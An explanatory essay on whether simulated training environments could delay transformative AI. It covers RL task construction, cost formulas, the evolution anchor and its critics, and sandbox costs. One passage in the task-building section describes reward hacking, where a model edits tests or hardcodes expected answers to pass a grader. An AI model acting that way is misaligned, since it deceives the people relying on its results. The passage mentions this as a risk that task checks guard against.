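# Whether simulated training environments could delay transformative AI

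## Training environments and what it means for them to hold back AI

A training environment is the setting in which an AI model acts while it learns. It consists of the actions the model can take and whatever determines their effects. Some environments are copies of software projects or office programs, and others are video games or physics engines. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe environments as central to how leading AI companies train their models and as a key bottleneck for further gains. If environments are hard to build well, slow to run or too unlike the real world, they might delay the arrival of far more capable AI. They might instead be a minor obstacle that companies can overcome by spending money, while the supply of chips or the lack of some crucial idea determines when that AI arrives.

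Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term in 2016 and found that most people took it to mean something much milder. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* corrects this by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The term is defined by AI's effects, and Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, meant it to be more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Training environments would therefore not have to teach every human skill, and teaching enough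 skill at scientific research might be sufficient.

In a well-known 2020 forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed that computing power is the bottleneck. Karnofsky, summarizing the forecast in *Forecasting transformative AI*, conceded that developers must also find a way to give a model a huge number of tries at the key task, and that this could be prohibitively difficult.

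### Learning to fix a bug

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an update to the model makes the better ones more likely. For example, a model might receive a user's bug report for a software project, along with a command line inside a container, which is a sealed-off copy of an operating system with the project installed. The model reads and edits files, perhaps runs the program, and submits its changes. A script then runs the project's tests. *SWE-World* (2026) describes the standard scoring rule, which gives 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 if any fail.

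The environment is the container, its files and the commands available in it. A task is one objective within an environment, together with its grader. Here the bug report sets the objective and the tests are the grader, but elsewhere the grader may be another AI model that marks the work against a rubric. A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the report to submitting the changes. The field uses these terms loosely. As Barber and Denain note, a coding environment often contains a single task, while one replica of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds, so the same number of "environments" can mean very different amounts of training material.

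The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes how an AI agent builds such a task. The agent takes a past change from a real project, returns the project to its state before the change, works out how to install everything and writes the grader. The tests must fail on the old code and pass once the original change is applied, and everything that worked before must still work. Reflection also checked that the description gave enough information to solve the task and that an incomplete solution could not pass. The latter check guards against reward hacking, which is getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task intended. For instance, a model may edit the tests or write code that just returns the expected answers.

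Learning then depends on comparison. Developers have the model attempt the same task many times; the software-repair experiments in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used 16 rollouts per task. Under a common method, which *DAPO* (2025) sets out, each rollout's score counts only relative to its group:

advantage = (score of the rollout − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

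The advantage determines how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from what it did in that rollout. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

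Tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails are nearly as wasteful. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that if the model solves a task with probability p, the expected number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. That is 3 attempts when p is 50%, and about 100 when p is 1% or 99%. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Tasks that the model always fails may still be useful later. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method that drops the tasks a model always solves but keeps the ones it always fails, because the improved model may partly solve them in a later pass.

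A task's usefulness for training depends on the model, and tasks become less useful as models improve. In the *DAPO* experiments, the number of problems the model solved every time kept rising during training. Reflection gathered several million tasks and kept nearly one million after filtering for quality and difficulty. A set of tasks that is large enough for one generation of models may be too small for the next.

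### Other sources of training signal

Models also learn from existing text, human demonstrations and, to a lesser extent so far, real-world use. A shortage of environments matters less if one of these other sources can make up for it.

Text gives the densest training signal, because a model learning to predict it learns from every token (a word or part of a word). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that in reinforcement learning, a model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a single score. Environments are attractive because they let a model take actions and see the outcomes, so it could do much better than it would by imitating experts. In a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a progression from internet text, to conversations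 written by contract workers, to environments. He thought the core problem at every stage was getting a large, diverse, high-quality collection of training material. He was also more optimistic about environments than about reinforcement learning itself, because he distrusted its scoring.

Training on demonstrations requires neither a grader nor a mix of good and bad attempts. According to Barber and Denain, this makes demonstrations practical where good examples are easy to produce but reliable grading is hard. Companies also save successful rollouts from training environments and use them as demonstrations, so the two sources of training data overlap.

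Learning from real-world use avoids the problem of unrealistic simulations, but mistakes have real consequences, and a hospital cannot reset a patient so that a model can try again. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) gives this as a reason to do most training in a learned world model, a neural network that simulates an environment by predicting what happens after each action, with only occasional practice in reality. If models did learn well from real use, pre-built environments might no longer matter. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes the environments pointless, or they will not, which means that artificial general intelligence is not imminent. This argument leaves out the possibility that training in environments could be how models acquire the ability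 to learn on the job.

### From games to office software

Around 2020 the question was mostly about simulated worlds and games, because that was where reinforcement learning worked. In *The Second Half*, written while he was a researcher at OpenAI, Shunyu Yao recounts that the company built Gym, a standard set of environments, and then tried to turn the internet and the computer into games. Its agents did very well at the video game Dota and at controlling a robotic hand, but they never came close to ordinary web browsing, and an agent that worked in one domain did not work in another. Yao's agent for text-based games needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not help with new ones. Given these results, general AI seemed to require either an enormous number of environments or one extraordinarily rich one.

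Training on text supplied the knowledge that Yao calls the missing piece. A model that already reads English and code will fix some bugs at the first attempt, so its pass rate starts above zero and further training has successes to reinforce. Software came early because, as Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains, automated tests can evaluate solutions at scale. Office work followed. *Gym-Anything* (2026) treats one or more ordinary applications, in a specified starting state, as an environment that a model operates by mouse and keyboard, and Barber and Denain found fast-growing interest in tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. The concern therefore shifted from the computation needed to simulate a rich world to the work of building and checking a great many small environments.

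### When environments would set the date

An input to AI development is a binding constraint if increasing that input alone would make transformative AI arrive noticeably sooner. Several inputs can be binding constraints at once. To see whether environments are one, suppose that tomorrow every AI company received for free all the good environments it could use, but got no extra chips, researchers or algorithms and could not spend the money it saved. Environments are a binding constraint if transformative AI would then arrive years earlier, but not if it would arrive only two weeks earlier.

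Training environments determine when transformative AI arrives only if they are a binding constraint, meaning that more or better environments would bring it sooner. Arguments that they are one often show only that progress would slow without environments, or that companies want more good ones than they can readily get.

There is decent evidence that training environments matter to AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing is only suggestive, since companies were also putting more computing power into this kind of training. Interviews by Barber and Denain also support the claim that environments are scarce. But environments can be both important and scarce without determining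 when transformative AI arrives. Suppose a company has a million good tasks and enough chips for 100 million rollouts. Its training would fail without the tasks, and its engineers would gladly take more. If it gets a second million, the same chips allow only 50 rollouts per task instead of 100, and the resulting model is slightly better. If transformative AI depends on a far larger model, whose data center will not open for five years, the extra tasks change its arrival date by perhaps a few weeks.

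In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, expects better environments to drive a substantial part of AI progress and accepts that good ones take time to acquire. He doubts that they will push progress above its trend, because earlier improvements in environments helped to produce that trend. Extrapolating the trend therefore already accounts for the difficulty of building environments, and forecasters should add a further delay only if there is reason to think the difficulty will get worse. Greenblatt allows that a breakthrough in making environments could speed up progress, so his view is compatible with environments limiting it to some degree.

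*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that training data and computing power are complements, so a company that spends heavily on one and neglects the other wastes most of its money. If the two had to come in fixed proportions, and a company already had them in balance, more of either alone would achieve nothing. By this test, neither would be a binding constraint, although a shortage of either would cause a delay. In practice the proportions can vary, because a company with few tasks can use each one more often. Even so, environments that are sufficient today could become a binding constraint if computing power grows faster than the supply of good tasks.

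### Four ways to cause a delay

Training environments could hold back transformative AI if they cost too much to run or build, if they don't produce general ability, or if they don't match the real world.

Running cost is the computation and time it takes to operate an environment during training. Building cost is the labor, money and computation it takes to create the environment and its tasks. A company pays the building cost once per task and the running cost on every rollout. Suppose it builds N tasks at a cost of b each, and uses each one for n rollouts over its lifetime. Let e be the cost of running the environment for one rollout, and m the cost of the model's own computation in that rollout. Then:

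total cost = N × b + N × n × (e + m)

cost per rollout = b/n + e + m

Erdil and colleagues, who sell environments and so have an interest in the answer, offer figures for a demanding task. At 500,000 tokens per rollout and $15 per million tokens, the model's computation costs $7.50 per rollout (m). With 64 rollouts in each training run and five runs, the task is used for 320 rollouts (n), and computation comes to $2,400 in total. If the task cost a plausible $1,000 to build, building adds only about $3 to each rollout. Greenblatt guesses at $0.10 to $1 per rollout and 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task. At the bottom of both ranges, building the same $1,000 task adds $10 to a rollout that otherwise costs $0.10. Reflection's training run was near the low end of Greenblatt's range for reuse, with over 100 million rollouts on nearly a million tasks, or about 100 per task.

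The remedies also differ. Reusing tasks lowers b/n but does not change e or m, and reuse is limited because the model stops learning from a task once it always solves it. Having AI models write the tasks lowers b, and a faster simulator lowers e.

The identity leaves out what a model learns from a rollout. A model may master thousands of tasks and improve little at anything else, in which case transfer, the extent to which ability learned in one setting shows up in another, is low. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, argued that this was true of the field in mid-2025, and that performance fell off rapidly outside the training contexts. A mismatch with the real world is a separate problem. A model trained on a flawless copy of one accounting program may learn nothing about law, while a model trained on a hundred varied but crude simulations may learn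 habits that fail with real tools. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) makes much the same distinction between diversity and fidelity, and adds that interaction without verification rewards plausible activity over finished work. Bad graders fall into more than one category. More labor can often fix them, which makes them a building cost, but for some goals nobody knows how to write a test that captures what a good result is.

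Both of these failures can raise costs. If transfer is weak, N has to grow until the tasks cover every kind of work that transformative AI requires. If simulations are too crude, b and e have to rise to make them faithful. The extreme case is the evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI that starts from all the brain activity in the evolution of animals. In that case, m is enormous in total and b covers a single world, but how large e would be is an open question.

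## The cost of simulating a world in which intelligence could evolve

Natural selection is the only process that has produced human-level intelligence. Rerunning it on computers would take an enormous amount of computation, but it might well work, so that amount could serve as a rough upper limit on the computation needed to build transformative AI. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate it. Her estimate, called the evolution anchor, is one of six in the forecast, each of which starts from something biological, such as the speed of the human brain or the size of the human genome.

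Her estimate was about 10^41 FLOP. This covers the activity of every animal's nervous system over hundreds of millions of years, but not the animals' environment, such as the ground, plants and weather. Critics argue that simulating evolution would require simulating the environment too, and that this might take far more computation than simulating the nervous systems.

### From worms to 1e41 FLOP

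Cotra multiplied two numbers:

total computation = time since the first nervous systems × computation per second in all nervous systems alive at once

Almost all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split off from other forms of life, about 600 million years (roughly 1e16 seconds) ago.

For the second number, she looked at nematodes, a group of tiny worms that live almost everywhere. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Cotra assumed that each worm performs the equivalent of 1e4 FLOP/s. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive at any time. Taking 1e21 as the middle of that range gives 1e25 FLOP/s for all of them together. Seven billion humans, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, come to 7e24, which is about the same. But humans have been this numerous only very recently, while tiny animals have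 probably always been abundant, so Cotra treated the nematode as the typical ancestor for the whole period. Then:

1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

For comparison, the most expensive training run of 2019 took about 1e23 FLOP. It produced AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. By this count, evolution used that much computation every hundredth of a second.

Cotra spread her estimate widely around 1e41, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. She skewed it towards lower values because developers might do better than natural selection. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on the other five.

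### A small weight and a popular ceiling

The evolution anchor has a weight of 10% in Cotra's forecast. She thought it about 80% likely that developers could train a transformative model with the computation in her "long-horizon" estimate or less. That estimate assumes a model about ten times the size of a human brain, which learns from tasks that take months or years to play out. She thought it about 90% likely that the computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. The 10% is the difference between these two probabilities, and covers cases in which developers need computation on the scale of evolution.

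Others were more interested in the 90%. A skeptic might doubt that a neural network the size of a brain would be as capable as a brain, and distrust every extrapolation from existing models, yet still accept that a full rerun of evolution would produce something intelligent. This might be the only one of the six estimates they give much weight. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that he found the anchor persuasive for this reason, even though it counted for little in the forecast itself. Karnofsky also emphasized it as an upper bound.

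Cotra gave several reasons for thinking 1e41 FLOP would probably be enough. Models had already learned to recognize objects and control movement fairly well using a minuscule fraction of the computation that evolution needed to produce those abilities. Natural selection is also wasteful. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals the habitat can feed, not on what would use computation efficiently. Survival and reproduction also depend heavily on luck, whereas developers could test directly for the abilities they want. Finally, a training run of 1e41 FLOP is so far beyond anything anyone has tried that she saw little reason to be confident it would fail. She put the chance that 1e41 FLOP would not be enough at 10%, thought 25% defensible, and could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

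She could have argued for a lower figure because natural selection is wasteful, but she left it at 1e41, partly to make up for costs she might have missed, such as the evolution of the precursors of neurons or simulating the DNA of the simplest animals. She did not list simulating the physical world among these costs. Her 90% is also conditional on developers having the data and environments they need.

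### Why the forecast has no term for the environment

For the estimates based on neural networks, Cotra calculated the computation needed for training as follows:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience, and H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience the model needs before it learns whether a change in its behavior helped. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. K and α describe how the amount of experience the model needs grows with P. The formula leaves out the computation needed to run the environment. Cotra assumed that this computation, e in the earlier rollout formula, is negligible next to m, the computation needed to run the model.

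Cotra thought that sources of training experience that need little computation would probably be enough to train a transformative model, but she was not confident. If a model learns from text, code, images, audio or video, its "environment" is a stream of words or pixels, and supplying these takes almost no computation compared with running a large model. Some abstract mathematical worlds also take very little computation to run, yet might be rich enough for extremely intelligent agents to develop in them.

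She was less sure about worlds with complex physics or other creatures, but still expected the model to account for most of the computation. As she understood it, running an agent that plays a video game takes about as much computation as running the game. Agents at the time were far from perfect, so a larger model could keep learning from the same game, and the model's share of the computation would grow. If a world needed several intelligent agents, they could all be copies of the model in training.

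If the environment takes as much compute to run as the model, leaving it out makes the estimate too low by a factor of two, which is trivial in a forecast whose inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The omission causes a serious error only if the environment takes hundreds or millions of times as much compute as the model. That seems unlikely for a very large model playing an ordinary video game, but much less clearly so for a worm with a few thousand synapses living in real soil.

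### Neurons need something to respond to

Sempere objects that nobody can work out what a neuron will do without knowing what stimuli reach it. When developers trained AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, they had to compute the state of the board as well as the program's own workings. Developers rerunning evolution would likewise have to compute the state of the world around each animal. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, agreed that counting only the neurons that fire probably saves orders of magnitude of computation. But a developer has to compute the surroundings to find out which neurons will fire.

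How much computation this adds depends on the world being simulated. Sempere's low-end example was Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a landscape of blocks, which runs on a home computer capable of about 500 billion (5e11) FLOP/s. His high-end example was an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere. For scale, he pointed to a £1.2 billion supercomputer for weather and climate simulation that performs 60 quadrillion (6e16) FLOP/s, and noted that simulating everything beneath the atmosphere would take additional computation. He concluded that the error could be many orders of magnitude, but did not claim to know its size.

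Neither machine would add a significant amount of computation. Cotra's figure for all nervous systems is 1e25 FLOP/s, and the weather supercomputer performs less than a hundred-millionth of that. Running it for the whole 1e16 seconds would add 6e32 FLOP to a total of 1e41. But these examples are much too coarse to settle whether the cost of simulating the environment matters. A weather model divides the air into cells that may be kilometers across, and it doesn't include fish, leaves or mud. The objection matters only if evolution needs a far more detailed world than either machine simulates.

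Misha Yagudin, who also reviewed the post, suggested how to judge the size of the error. An environment that adds 10% to the total compute is within the forecast's precision. One that takes as much compute as the brains is concerning, ten times as much would be a mistake, and ten billion times as much would be a disaster.

Cotra's total already includes part of the environment. The most complicated things around most animals are other animals, and she counted the nervous systems of predators, prey, rivals and mates. She left out animals' bodies, plants, microbes and the physical surroundings, which may still take a lot of computation to simulate. Simple organisms solve difficult problems without neurons, for instance through their immune systems, and a division into "neurons" and "environment" counts all of that as environment.

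### A graphics card for every plot of land

A commenter on Sempere's post estimated how detailed the simulated world could be without changing the compute estimate much. If the brains take 1e25 FLOP/s, adding 4e24 for the world would raise the total by only 40%. Spread over Earth's surface of about 5e14 square meters, that is roughly 1e10 FLOP/s per square meter, or 1e12 for each plot of 10 by 10 meters. A high-end graphics card can do about 1e12 FLOP/s, and the commenter thought this would probably be enough for detailed physics.

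Sempere's figure is more generous than it may sound, because it would give every plot on the planet, even in the middle of the ocean, enough computing power to run Minecraft. Developers could also simulate a smaller planet with more habitable land, or allocate less computing power to empty areas and more to areas with animals.

The same amount looks much less generous when the animals share it out. The table gives unrounded figures.

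| Sharing 4e24 FLOP/s among | Number | FLOP/s for each | FLOP/s of its own nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square meters of Earth's surface | 5e14 | 8e9 | – |
| Plots of 10 by 10 meters | 5e12 | 8e11 | – |
| Animals the size of a human | 1e10 | 4e14 | 1e15 |
| Nematodes | 1e21 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Each human-sized animal could have nearly photorealistic surroundings for less than half the compute needed to simulate its brain. Each nematode would have 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate everything it touches, tastes and pushes against. The average square meter has two million nematodes, so one graphics card would have to simulate the surroundings of all 200 million nematodes in 100 square meters. If each nematode instead had 1e11 FLOP/s, the equivalent of a modest graphics card, simulating the world would take 1e32 FLOP/s, ten million times as much as simulating all the brains. This would raise the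 evolution anchor from 1e41 to 1e48 FLOP.

Cotra's assumption that the model takes more compute than the environment is most plausible for large models and least plausible for the early part of evolution, when every animal had a tiny nervous system. An environment that runs on a card performing 1e11 FLOP/s takes little compute compared with a human brain, but far more than a worm's.

The commenter answered that the worms probably don't matter much. This may be right, but Cotra's derivation treats the nematode as the average ancestor. If evolution had to pass through a long period of small, simple animals, developers might need to get those animals' surroundings right too. But they might be able to skip most of that period. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a thought experiment about what developers could build with a trillion times more computing power, includes an artificial evolution that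 starts with small brains but uses only a fraction of its computation on them. The idea for this evolution comes from a short story in which the creators of a virtual world redesign its physics to be easier to compute and more likely to lead to intelligent life, instead of trying to make it accurate.

Simulating such a world could take very little compute. Another commenter similarly suggested that a rerun of evolution might look like playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. The rerun would take a huge amount of compute in total, but the environment's share need not be larger than in other kinds of training. However, nobody has shown that intelligence would evolve in a simple world. This uncertainty weakens the anchor, which people found persuasive because evolution did produce intelligence on Earth.

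### What a count of FLOP leaves out

One person who replied to this calculation doubted that the world could be divided so neatly. Animals, water and air move between plots, so the computers would have to exchange information constantly. Large weather simulations already do this, with each processor handling one region and passing the conditions at its edges to its neighbors. These exchanges need not add many FLOP, but the computers have to wait for each other's data. Developers could avoid the delay by sealing the plots off, but then species could not spread from one plot to another, and a large population could not evolve together.

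Using less computation on empty areas creates a different problem. When an animal walks into a previously empty valley, the valley must look as though rivers had been flowing and plants growing there all along. The program must either store a lot of information about places without animals or generate a plausible history when an animal arrives. Storage takes memory, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

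Elapsed time is a more serious problem. To finish the simulation within ten years, a company would have to simulate 1e16 seconds of evolution in about 3e8 seconds, or 30 million times faster than real life. If the program updated the world 100 times per simulated second, each update would have to take about a third of a nanosecond. Light travels only ten centimeters in that time, so computers simulating neighboring plots could barely communicate between updates. The brains would have to run at the same speed, so the evolution anchor has this problem even without a simulated world, but a world that all the animals share makes it worse. Faster generations or a shorter history would help. Running many separate worlds at once would help less, because evolution builds each change on earlier ones.

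The commenter who proposed the graphics cards accepted that the simulation would take a very long time, perhaps dozens of years, even with enough computing power. They thought this did not matter because the anchor is a thought experiment about whether a given amount of computation would be enough. That is a fair defense of 1e41 as an amount of computation, but the long running time makes the anchor less useful for predicting dates, because a company may be able to afford 1e41 FLOP decades before it could finish using them.

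Another commenter pointed out that learning algorithms and simulators may not improve at the same rate. Cotra's forecast assumes that the computation needed for each anchor falls over the years as algorithms improve, and it bases the rate on measurements of machine learning. Those measurements are weak evidence of how quickly physics simulation becomes more efficient. If learning became 1,000 times more efficient while simulation stayed the same, the brains would need 1e22 FLOP/s instead of 1e25, but the world would still need 4e24. The total would fall by a factor of less than four, and simulating the world, which looked like a minor part of the total in 2020, would take 400 times as much computation as the brains.

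In reply, the first commenter noted that Cotra's spreadsheet lets users choose a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor, but this doesn't show that the default rates are right. The commenter also argued, more convincingly, that companies will almost certainly find a cheaper route to transformative AI long before they can afford anything like the evolution anchor, so how quickly the anchor's cost falls hardly matters.

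### An attempt to revise the anchor

In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt, two participants in a mentorship program, tried to quantify Sempere's objection. They explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that they gave up after about 20 hours. They spent about five hours trying to estimate how much computation a simulated Earth would need, but could not tell how that amount would grow as the number of interacting things rose far beyond what present simulations handle. They spent another fifteen looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve.

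To make the simulation feasible, they would have had to assume a smaller world with fewer animals. The result would then be only a guess about what evolution might have needed to produce intelligence, rather than a description of what it did need. This seemed to them to defeat the purpose of the evolution anchor.

They instead collected other people's estimates, which differ enormously. For Sempere's examples, they multiplied the speed of the hardware by the length of evolution, and got 5e27 FLOP for Minecraft and at least 4e29 for an atmosphere simulated on an older supercomputer. Both are negligible next to 1e41. The second figure is too high, because that supercomputer simulates a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using about 4e16 FLOP, or 5e11 FLOP per simulated second. At that level of detail, simulating an entire atmosphere takes about as much computation as one game of Minecraft.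 The computation required evidently depends far more on the level of detail than on the size of the world.

At the other extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom. The estimate starts with ten billion people of about 1e28 atoms each, and multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment. Simulating these atoms for 1e16 seconds, at only 1 FLOP per atom per second, would take 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think 1 FLOP is far too low, because atoms affect one another and the computation needed rises faster than the number of atoms. They also call the factor of a million arbitrary, and doubt that every atom in every human body mattered for the evolution of intelligence.

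Ege Erdil, later one of the three authors of *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, approached the problem through energy. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit. Earth's energy budget of about 4e24 joules a year would allow at most 1e47 erasures a year, if they took place at the very low temperature of 3 kelvin. Erdil then made four reductions:

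- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- 4 to 5 because real physical systems are much less efficient than the limit
- 2 to 3 because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution
- 2 because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

This left about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. The total ranges from 1e43 FLOP, with every reduction at its highest, to 1e46, with every reduction at its lowest.

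Ahuja and Schmidt revised Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP by assuming that living things turn energy into computation about as efficiently as a human brain or a whole human body does. This gave lower totals of 6e40 FLOP using the brain and 2e40 using the body. They regard these as upper limits because the average organism is probably less efficient than a human at processing information.

It is somewhat reassuring that a method based on energy agrees with one based on counting worms, but the agreement does not answer Sempere's objection. A computer may need far more energy to simulate a waterfall than the falling water releases. The energy that reached Earth therefore sets no limit on the computation needed to simulate Earth, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. Their work improved the estimate for simulating brains, but not for simulating the rest of the world.

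They also mention a critique by Jennifer Lin, who listed three things that a rerun of evolution would need beyond neurons: a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs to search through, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the world. Lin thought the environment could take a significant share of the computation, but given the state of virtual reality, she did not expect the technology for building it to delay transformative AI.

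### Only successful planets have observers

Even a perfect simulation of Earth might not produce intelligence a second time. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" discusses this problem. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, whether it evolves on nearly every planet with animals or on one in a trillion. The evolution of intelligence on Earth with 1e41 FLOP of nervous activity therefore does not show that another attempt of the same size would probably succeed.

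If each attempt succeeds with probability p, developers would need 1/p attempts on average. If p is one in a million, the expected compute would be a million times 1e41 FLOP, or 1e47 FLOP. Any compute needed to simulate the environment would grow by the same factor.

Erdil tried to estimate the size of this correction using a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligent life has to pass through several "hard steps", each very unlikely to happen in the time available. Hanson's central scenario has about six such steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and one expanding civilization for every 1e20 planets. Simulating that many planets would be infeasible, but developers could instead simulate one planet for much longer. This would be far more effective than many short runs, because when n steps are all unlikely, the chance of completing them within a time T is roughly proportional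 to T^n. With six steps, a run would have to last about 2,000 times as long as Earth's history to have a good chance of success, because 2,000^6 is roughly 1e20. With twelve steps it would have to last about 50 times as long, and with three about 5 million times. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor somewhere between 1e41 and 1e47.

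A correction may not be necessary. In Hanson's model, hard steps tend to be evenly spaced over the history of life, so the last one would have happened around 300 million years ago. Erdil argued that the abilities most relevant to general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years. If so, they probably did not require a hard step. Steps that came before the first neurons, such as the origin of life, don't matter either, because a simulation could start with animals that already have simple nervous systems. The correction applies only if a hard step occurred between those animals and the ancestors of the great apes. This argument relies heavily on Hanson's model, and Ahuja and Schmidt caution that the numbers also rely heavily on it.

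Observation selection effects also make it harder to say how detailed a simulated world must be. Biologists can study only one planet where human-level intelligence evolved. They cannot compare it with similar planets that lacked tides, seasons or parasites to find out which of these were necessary for intelligence to evolve.

### How much a higher ceiling delays the forecast

Simulating the world could add nothing to the evolution anchor or raise it by many orders of magnitude, and no one has found a principled way to narrow the range. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the anchor as an upper bound. For example, if the amount of computation companies could afford grew tenfold every five years, and the anchor rose by six orders of magnitude, they would be able to afford it 30 years later. A skeptic who accepted that AI would arrive this century only because companies could afford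 evolution's computation by then has good reason to be less sure.

Most forecasts would barely change. Sempere himself suggested changing one's views by about 0.1% if one keeps a careful forecast and has no particular interest in the evolution anchor, and by about 10% if one strongly favors Cotra's forecast over its rivals and would replace the anchor with something much longer. If no one could afford the computation the anchor requires, the probability in Cotra's forecast would also fall by at most ten percentage points at any given date, because the anchor has only 10% of the weight. The other 80% that she assigned to known routes depends on routes that need less computation and don't require anyone to simulate the history of life.

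The anchor may also deserve less weight than Cotra gave it. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn suggested cutting its weight to 3%, arguing that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient compared with the methods developers use. By 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt considered the whole set of biological estimates less informative than two years earlier, because forecasters could now extrapolate from the progress of real models. Those models learned mostly from text, and their environments were programs and games that ran on ordinary computers. The relevant cost for them is the cost of running a web browser or a software test many millions of times.

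## What running environments costs in current training

Running environments is a small part of what companies now pay for training. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the service that supplies Amazon's training runs with sandboxes, the containers in which a model runs commands and edits files. They estimate that in three groups of coding runs, the sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs, the chips that run and update the model. In the earlier rollout formula, e was only a few percent of m. Free sandboxes would have cut the combined bill by less than 4%, and sandboxes ten times as expensive would have raised it by about 15 to 35%.

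The dollar cost of running environments doesn't include lost time. GPUs may sit idle while a container starts or a test runs, and some tasks include steps that no computer can speed up.

### Where the time goes

The time in a training step goes to generating the model's actions, running the environment, grading the results, and updating the model. In a software-repair task, the first two typically alternate 30 to 50 times. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2025) timed an 8-billion-parameter model training on such tasks with 32 GPUs. The average step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, updating the model 23%, and starting the environments 15%.

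Starting an environment means downloading an image, the file that holds the operating system and the project, and launching a container from it. When hundreds of containers start at once, they can saturate the network and the disks. The average step time rose to 513 seconds when some environments timed out, and starting environments took 78% of the rollout time in those steps. Gao and colleagues saw such timeouts in about one in ten steps in production. At that rate, timeouts would lengthen training by only about 4%.

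*AutoForge* (2025) reports a similar balance for AI-generated environments. The model took about six times as long as the environment, so the environment accounted for about 14% of their combined time. The environment spent nearly all of that time waiting for a second language model that simulated a user, and almost none executing tool calls.

Some papers report much higher shares of training time for rollouts as a whole. *VenusRL* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which rollouts took over 70% of training time. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment they took 81.8%, even though they had four times as many GPUs as model updates. These figures include the time the model spends generating its own output, so they are weak evidence that environments are slow.

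Yan and colleagues found that the GPUs that update the model spent 65 to 78% of each step waiting for finished rollouts. To explain the waits, they traced 3,734 steps and broke down the time taken by the rollout that ended each wait. Getting a sandbox for the rollout took at most 0.9% of step time. Getting a fresh second sandbox for grading took 4.5 to 6.8%, and running the tests took 8 to 11%, or 38% when there were two sets of tests. In the runs the team sampled, the sandboxes were idle 74 to 91% of the time, waiting for the model's next action.

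The team also tried making the environments faster. In three pairs of training runs, one run in each pair kept a pool of grading sandboxes ready, which cut the typical wait for a sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. After the first step, the runs with the pool were only 8.7 seconds per step faster on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 38 seconds faster to 21 seconds slower. The pool also increased reserved processor time to about two and a half times its previous level. These runs show no sign of a large benefit, but three pairs are too few to rule out a modest one.

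### Idle chips and slow containers

A slow tool can waste GPU time worth far more than the tool itself costs to run. *VenusRL* explains that a rollout waiting for a tool still occupies a slot on a GPU. Developers can let other rollouts use the GPU in the meantime, but its memory is limited. The other rollouts may push out the paused rollout's stored intermediate results, which the GPU then has to recompute when the tool finishes. Keeping GPUs busier therefore doesn't always make training faster.

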